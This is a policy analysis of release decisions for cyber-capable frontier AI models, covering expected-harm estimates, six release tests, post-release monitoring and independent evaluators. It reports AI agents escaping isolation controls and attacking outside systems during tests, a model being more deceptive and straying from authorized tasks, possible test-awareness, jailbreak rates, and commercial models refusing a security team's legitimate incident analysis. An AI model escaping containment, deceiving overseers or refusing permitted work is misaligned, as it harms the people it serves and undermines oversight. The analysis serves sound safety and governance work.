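By then OpenAI had already decided to release Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold but that its safeguards are sufficient. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It does not appear to have published a general standard for Critical safeguards before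 the release, so outsiders could see some of Astra's scores without knowing what scores were required for release.

### The expected harm from wider access

Anterola and colleagues put numbers on words such as "severe" by applying their formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. They assign ransomware against large companies 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million in harm per success, or $100 billion a year.

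They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 of these attempts. The added attempts would succeed 60 percent of the time, the same rate at which the model completed the simulated attack (6 out of 10 tries). That comes to $12 billion a year in extra harm. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

| Access to a Mythos-level model | Extra harm per year, central estimate | Range, depending on the present cost of cybercrime |
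|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year, an amount they take from the California law. The law applies that amount to a single incident, while their estimates add up many small ones. They conclude that public access to the most advanced models, even with ordinary safeguards, would cause too much harm. Vetted access might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that it kept attackers out. To stay below $1 billion a year, a provider would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level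 under public access.

The paper warns against using its illustrative inputs for release decisions without independent validation. For example, it assumes that safety filters would remove only about 40 percent of the exposure. If Fable 5's classifiers removed 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about $7 billion, which is still above the limit.

The model also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. About 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and business email fraud, where the authors think defensive AI is most developed. They calculate that even if defensive AI canceled out all of that harm, more than $18 billion would remain.

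The calculation also omits any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway, counting only the attacks that AI would add, so the estimate is too low. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50 to 60 percent, that would cause another $20 billion in harm.

### What changes the decision

Suppose public access to a model would add 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent of them would succeed, and each success would cost $1 million. The expected harm would be $20 million a year. If vetting users cut the number of added attacks to a tenth, the expected harm would fall to $2 million a year.

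Releasing the model to everyone, with a classifier in place, is worthwhile if the benefit to the people who gain access exceeds the added harm.

| Share of attacks the classifier misses | Harm after release | Increase over vetted access | Release if the added benefit is $3 million? | Release if it is $15 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $20 million | $18 million | No | No |
| 50 percent | $10 million | $8 million | No | Yes |
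| 20 percent | $4 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10 percent | $2 million | None | Yes | Yes |

The classifier's false positives can also reverse the decision. If the classifier misses half the attacks and blocks enough legitimate work to cut the benefit from $15 million to $7 million, release does more harm than good.

Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose one attack in 100,000 would shut down a power grid and cost $5 billion. With 1,000 attacks a year, that adds $50 million to the expected annual harm of unfiltered public access, more than twice the harm from all the ordinary attacks. No developer could measure such a small probability by watching its customers for a few months, so the decision would depend on an estimate that nobody can check well.

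### When rivals catch up

Restricting a model prevents less harm if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a GPT-5.5-level model causes $55.9 billion in extra harm a year, and GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Releasing a Mythos-level model as well would therefore add about $12 billion a year rather than $67.9 billion.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem by asking how quickly different groups can find a substitute for a restricted model. They might steal its weights, train a copy on its answers, or use a foreign rival. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ* per year, then the expected capability that an immediate release gives the group, compared with restriction, after *t* years is:

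*added capability = q × e^(−λt)*

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and *e^(−λt)* is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the restricted model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, there is a 39 percent chance that an attacker still has no substitute and a 50 percent chance that a defender has none. If the restricted model is equally useful to both, defenders have lost more capability to the restriction than sophisticated attackers have.

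This does not mean that release is better, because opportunistic attackers, such as a teenager with no money or technical skill, may have no substitute for the model. Release then gives them nearly its full benefit. A rival's model makes restricting this group's access less useful only if it is about as easy for them to get and use. For example, Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommended at least 64 specialized chips to run it.

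Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Restricted access was best in 18 percent of them, and publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent. When Commey varied the assumptions over narrower or wider ranges, the share for restricted access was between 8 and 32 percent. These shares are not probabilities. The model's four policies also do not include general release on the provider's own servers, which would be easier to reverse than publishing the weights.

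According to Commey, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests during 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. However, the estimate covers only a few long attack simulations, and a model that matches another's test scores may not give criminals a working substitute.

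Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not prevent one, because if the weakest competitor kept lowering its standards, other companies could lower theirs too while each staying slightly above it.

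A fixed baseline shows how much danger has increased over several years, even when each model is only slightly more dangerous than its latest rival. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A developer could compare a model with today's tools to decide whether restricting it would help, and with the 2021 tools to report the total increase in danger since then.

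### A head start for defenders

Even a temporary restriction can prevent harm if defenders use the time to fix their systems. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, makes this argument and expects open models to approach the abilities of today's best models. But a company that finds a flaw with a restricted model gains nothing until someone writes a fix and customers install it.

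Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Defenders put protection in place at rate *μ*, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average. They have a 32 percent chance of finishing first with a head start of two months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and a 70 percent chance with a head start of a year.

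Extending the restriction does not help much if defenders are slow. If they need two years on average and attackers need three months, defenders have only an 11 percent chance of finishing first, however long the restriction lasts. In that case the developer would do better to pay for repairs or admit more defenders.

Commey recommends ending a head start when defenders have reached particular milestones rather than on a fixed date. Useful measures include:

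- the share of severe flaws that have a tested repair
- the share of affected computers on which people have installed it
- coverage of widely used open-source software
- help for hospitals, water companies and others that cannot make the repairs themselves

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and sends them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly those people fix the flaws.

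Counting repairs can overstate safety because the model may have found only some of the flaws. Before the head start ends, defenders could scan the repaired software again with the same model. Finding few new severe flaws would be better evidence than the repair count that public access to that model was safer. Defenders would still have to repeat the process for a more capable model.

A developer may also have commercial reasons to release a capability too late or too early. Commey notes that restriction protects revenue from privileged customers, while early release can attract users and hurt a competitor. An outside group should therefore help decide whether defenders have reached the milestones.

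### Six tests for release

A developer could combine these concerns in six tests and set the limits before seeing the results. Otherwise it could keep asking for more data, as the FDA did with fentanyl.

| Test | Evidence | The model fails if | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift over available tools | Testers attempt severe attacks with the safeguarded model and with the best alternatives | It completes more attacks than the alternatives, beyond a preset limit | Companies make some comparisons; public limits are only proposed |
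| Safeguard robustness | Skilled testers attack the launch version for a fixed time | They find a universal jailbreak or complete too many severe tasks | Companies run such tests but publish no general passing mark |
| Burden | Professionals submit samples of legitimate work | The safeguards block too much in any one profession, or an emergency override takes too long | Companies publish some figures; using them as a release condition is a proposal |
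| Reversibility | Staff practice withdrawing one capability | Withdrawal takes too long, or people can download the weights | Hosting is common; required drills are a proposal |
| Defender readiness | Defenders count installed repairs and scan again | Too many severe flaws remain | Companies give some defenders early access; required milestones are a proposal |
| Independent confirmation | Outside experts test the launch version and publish their judgment | They find that it fails another test, or lack the access to decide | Outside tests are common; binding certification is a proposal |

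Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for any model that completes the simulated 32-step network attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Testers would also fix the amount of computing in advance, because models do better with more. A single success is easy to recognize, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. The success count is therefore more useful for starting a review than for deciding whether to release the model.

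Safeguard tests need to account for repeated attempts. Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate means about one jailbreak request in 12 got through. An attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries if each attempt had the same independent chance, but real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close an account after the first few. Testers should therefore measure whether an attacker can finish a harmful task before the provider stops it, and could use Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale to decide which successes are serious enough to fail the model.

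A low average burden on users can hide the cases where access matters most. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's security team tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A good test of burden would include emergencies like this as well as everyday programming.

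A release is much harder to reverse when the weights are open, so developers need other evidence before publishing them. For example, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models by training them to be harmful before it released them in 2025. Toh and Jain would require developers to show that safeguards survive this kind of training. They would also have an independent body assign every model to an access tier, with the most capable models available only to vetted users. Their rule would prevent general release of a model like Fable 5 even if its classifiers worked very well.

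OpenAI's framework calls for outside testing only if the company considers it necessary and suitable testers are available. UK AISI and the US government have tested models before release, but a developer can generally release a model even if testers object. Certification would be stronger evidence if the certifying body could refuse to certify a model, had full access to it, and did not depend on the developer for repeat business.

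Developers should not average the tests, because a low burden cannot make up for safeguards that fail. A model that gives attackers almost nothing they lack can move to general release even with imperfect safeguards. If it would help attackers substantially, the safeguards must be robust, the provider must be able to withdraw the capability, and outsiders must confirm both. Burden and defender readiness then help decide which features to release and when. Applying the tests in this order would be clearer for developers than the eight-factor test for controlled drugs, which does not say how much weight each factor carries.

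### When the danger is the model's own conduct

All six tests assume that a person causes the harm. Vetting users does not help when the model itself goes beyond its task.

The agent that broke into Hugging Face was working in one of OpenAI's internal tests of cyber ability. OpenAI had reduced the agent's safeguards to measure what it could do, but nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of its research systems.

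OpenAI then built a test that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, with the usual safeguards off for both. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but a model might behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists behaving differently under evaluation as a risk that needs more research.

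A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had canceled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

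Limiting GPT-6.1 Astra to security professionals would not have solved this problem. Professionals might even give the model more dangerous tools and access to more important systems than ordinary customers would. For such a model, the developer needs evidence that it stays within its instructions, that monitors can stop it when it does not, and that the environment it runs in limits the damage. These safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that interrupted tasks running through the API would stop.

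On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The article does not show how many employees held each view, but they had seen evidence that outsiders had not.

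Some staff were considering whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face incident supports this. Anterola and colleagues estimate that internal use causes almost no cyber harm, but they count only misuse by insiders, intruders and thieves, not the model's own actions. A developer should therefore test how a model behaves before giving it broad access to the company's systems. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider internal use.

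## Monitoring after release

Before a release, a developer can only estimate how often people will attack its safeguards and how much damage they will do. Afterward it can begin to measure both, but it needs a separate record of each. iPLEDGE logged nearly every isotretinoin authorization, yet its registry had no data on the causes of about half the pregnancies in its last reporting period.

### Three kinds of measure

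An AI provider needs to know whether its safeguard operated, whether misuse got through anyway, and whether real-world harm changed. Each count needs to be compared with a total, such as the number of users, because ten banned accounts would be alarming among 1,000 vetted users but trivial among 100 million customers.

| Question | What to count | Denominator | What the figure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
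| Did the safeguard operate? | Sessions the classifier screened | All sessions | Attacks it screened and wrongly allowed |
| | Harmless requests it blocked | A random sample of harmless requests | Users who gave up and left |
| Did misuse get through? | Harmful tasks that hired testers complete on the live service | All the tasks they attempted | Techniques the testers do not know |
| | Confirmed malicious accounts | All active accounts | Attackers nobody caught |
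| Did harm change? | Attacks that investigators trace to the model | All the attacks they investigated | Attacks that leave no sign of which model helped |

The provider can collect most of the data on safeguards and misuse from its own servers. For data on harm, it depends on police, insurers and security agencies, whose figures seldom identify the AI model involved. For example, according to a Verizon report cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. This percentage has a clear denominator, but it could rise simply because break-ins with stolen passwords became less common, and it does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

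### One real case in a thousand flags

Suppose customers have 10 million sessions with a model and 100 of those sessions are malicious. A monitor flags 99 percent of the malicious sessions and 1 percent of the rest:

*true flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99*

*false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999*

About one flag in 1,000 is a real case. If each flag takes five minutes to review, staff need more than 8,000 hours to find 99 malicious sessions.

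A second automated check, like the one behind Fable 5's cybersecurity probe, makes the work manageable. If it keeps 90 percent of the real cases and clears 99 percent of the false alarms, about 89 malicious sessions and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, so one flag in 12 is real, but the provider misses 11 malicious sessions instead of one.

Reading unflagged sessions at random is a poor way to find what the monitor missed. With the single monitor, about 9.9 million sessions go unflagged, and one of them is malicious. Staff who read 100,000 of them would have a 1 percent chance of finding it.

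Planted attacks work better, in which outside testers use ordinary accounts to attempt harmful tasks on the live service and the monitoring staff don't know which accounts are theirs. If none of 150 attempts succeeds, the provider can be 95 percent confident that such attacks succeed less than about 2 percent of the time. Attackers with better techniques may succeed more often.

Providers also have to keep changing what they look for. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that it could distinguish the most dangerous users by the techniques they requested, but not by the platform they used. It expects the techniques to become a weaker signal as more attackers build software that lets a model carry out the stages of an attack by itself. Monitors would then have to recognize that software as well as individual requests.

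### What zero incidents can show

Now suppose that a provider observes no harmful event in 10 million sessions. If each session independently has the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is *(1 − p)^n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

For 10 million sessions, the bound is about 3 in 10 million, so a record with no harmful events is still compatible with 300 in the next billion sessions. That number could be acceptable if the events are stolen passwords, but not if they are attacks on hospitals.

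Even this bound is too optimistic, because it assumes the provider would learn of every harmful event. If the provider learns of only one in ten, the upper bound rises to 3 events per million sessions, or 3,000 per billion.

The assumption that sessions are independent and equally risky also fails when there are adversaries. Ten million conversations about recipes and spreadsheets provide almost no evidence about what a criminal could do next month with a new jailbreak. Once the criminal publishes the jailbreak, many sessions become dangerous at the same time.

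### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published some of the best recent evidence on actual attacks. In the spring of 2026 it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Software makers then began issuing patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

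On November 3, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements may be right, because the attacks in the later report used familiar kinds of weakness, not newly discovered ones. But a provider that relied on the published data would have had no warning of the rise for about two months.

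The close timing of releases also makes it easy to blame the wrong product. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and OpenAI released Astra the same month, while Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. If a comparison of attacks before and after September showed a rise, any of the three could be responsible.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers were combining hacking software built for security testers with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The agency said these tools gave a typical attacker no new capability but made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

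This is weak evidence against the general release of hosted models, since no provider's safeguards apply to an open model on a criminal's own computer. It doesn't rule out the use of hosted models either, because a reseller may be passing requests to a leading company's model through someone else's account, and Martin does not say how many attacks involved resellers.

Investigators could narrow this down by taking access codes and timestamps from an attacker's server and asking providers to check these against their logs. They could then calculate the share of investigated attacks that match each provider's model. This would miss attacks whose records the provider had deleted.

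### Who checks the company

Company teams see the most evidence of jailbreaks and misuse, and they decide how much of it to publish. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but the public has no similar right to that information.

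Victims report incidents to agencies such as the NCSC, which can publish the overall pattern. Victims usually know what the attacker broke into, but not which AI model the attacker used.

Government testers can publish findings that a developer dislikes. UK AISI reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network it had built, and on December 1 the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. These tests measure a model's capabilities, not how customers use it. Governments can also keep results private; for example, the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic's summary.

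Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

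METR has publicly criticized Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response.

The redactions are a larger problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR made that estimate in its November 5 report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR had spent eleven weeks on the work, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, conducted about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing evidence, Anthropic refused. In the company's letter of December 4, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others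 to verify.

Redaction can be less extensive than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of both reports at least know how much evidence is missing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic said that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal chat, and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen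 the relationships.

The assessors' publication rights have important exceptions:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
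- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The rule on internal models matters most for release decisions. If Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public before OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

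Apollo Research and OpenAI are already in dispute over Apollo's access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use for signs that models try to subvert human control. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that such limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

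Six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). They must choose the auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI counts its four assessors toward its commitments under the accord.

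| Who checks | What they can see | What they can publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | All the records the company keeps | Whatever the company allows | They work for the company |
| Incident reporters and security agencies | Damage to victims | Overall patterns | They seldom know which model helped |
| Government testers | Models and safeguards that developers share | Their results, unless secret | They measure ability, not customers' misuse |
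| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Its conclusions, with required redactions | Others cannot check the removed evidence |
| OpenAI's assessors | Records and models within an agreed assignment | Reports, subject to redaction and other limits | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Companies choose them before the standards exist |

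Critics disagree about whether giving evaluators more access would solve the problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators with little time and shallow access miss dangerous abilities. They note that two groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also acknowledge that deeper access carries a risk, because an evaluator who studies a classifier learns about weaknesses that would help an attacker if the information leaked.

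Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and has social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop those methods.

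Her objection applies less to misuse, where an auditor could plant attacks and count how many succeed. But the embedded evaluators mostly study other things. METR's November report covered the speed of AI research, and OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. None of this would show how many customers misuse a model after general release.

### Triggers fixed in advance

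The triggers below are a proposal, and their numbers are illustrative. A provider would publish its own before release, along with the names of the people in each role. The severity levels come from Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, on which CJS-3 is high and CJS-4 is critical.

| Change | Measure | Deadline | Who decides | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen a safeguard | Reviewers find at least 90 percent of blocked requests in one category harmless, and a narrower classifier stops as many planted attacks | 30 days | Head of safeguards, after an outside evaluator confirms the figures | iPLEDGE's lockout delayed women 173,311 times and detected 12 pregnancies |
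| Tighten a safeguard | Testers complete more than 3 of 150 planted severe tasks in a month | 7 days | Head of safeguards | The FDA kept asking for data on unsafe fentanyl prescriptions |
| Withdraw one capability | Reviewers confirm a CJS-3 jailbreak in one field | 24 hours | Head of incident response | All customers lost Fable 5 over a cybersecurity problem |
| Withdraw the whole model | Reviewers confirm a CJS-4 jailbreak that affects several fields or survives a partial withdrawal | 4 hours | Chief executive, or a designated official with legal authority if the company refuses | Commerce barred access for foreign nationals without a published threshold, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone |

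If the head of safeguards misses the deadline for tightening safeguards, the stricter setting should take effect automatically, so that the provider cannot delay it by ordering another study. If the head of safeguards misses the deadline for loosening them, the existing safeguards should stay in place, but the provider should have to publish its reason and a new date.

The tightening trigger would sometimes be wrong. If testers' true success rate were 1 percent, chance alone would set it off about one month in 15. At a true rate of 5 percent, it would go off in more than nine months out of ten. A provider could run more tests to reduce both false alarms and misses.

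After a full withdrawal, the company or official who ordered it should publish the reasons within a week, leaving out details that would help attackers. The order should expire after two weeks unless they renew it based on new evidence. Before access is restored, outside testers should repeat the planted attacks, including variations on the one that caused the withdrawal.

National attack figures should prompt a review, but they should not be enough on their own to change access to a particular model. If they were, the NCSC's November report would have justified restricting Fable 5 or Astra because of attacks that criminals may have carried out with open models.

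### Privacy and displacement

Monitoring exposes many innocent people's conversations to find a few attackers. In the first calculation, staff who reviewed every flag would read 99,999 harmless sessions, some of which might contain medical questions or company secrets. A second automated check reduces the number of sessions staff read, and a provider can log each time an employee opens a conversation, as Anthropic promised to do during Fable 5's 30-day retention period.

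Customers may also have to accept monitoring as a condition of use. Google Cloud requires them to consent to a safety addendum for each project before they turn on Fable 5. Forrester warned that government officials might one day see data that a company collected for safety. It also expected security teams to start sharing prompts that get around Fable 5's fallbacks. Employees who use those prompts for legitimate work would look like attackers to a monitor, so an overly strict safeguard can make misuse harder to detect.

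Some hospitals, banks and law firms cannot let a provider keep any of their data, so nobody can search their past sessions for a newly discovered jailbreak. If a quarter of sessions leave no record, finding no sign of the jailbreak in the rest doesn't rule out its use in that quarter. The lack of records also gives attackers a reason to steal or buy accounts at these organizations.

Close monitoring can also drive misuse to places nobody monitors. If criminals leave a hosted model for an open one, the provider's count of malicious accounts falls while the number of attacks stays the same or rises. The provider might mistake this for a drop in overall misuse and loosen its safeguards. To detect the shift, it would have to compare its count with outside attack data and have testers check whether resellers are offering its model under other names.
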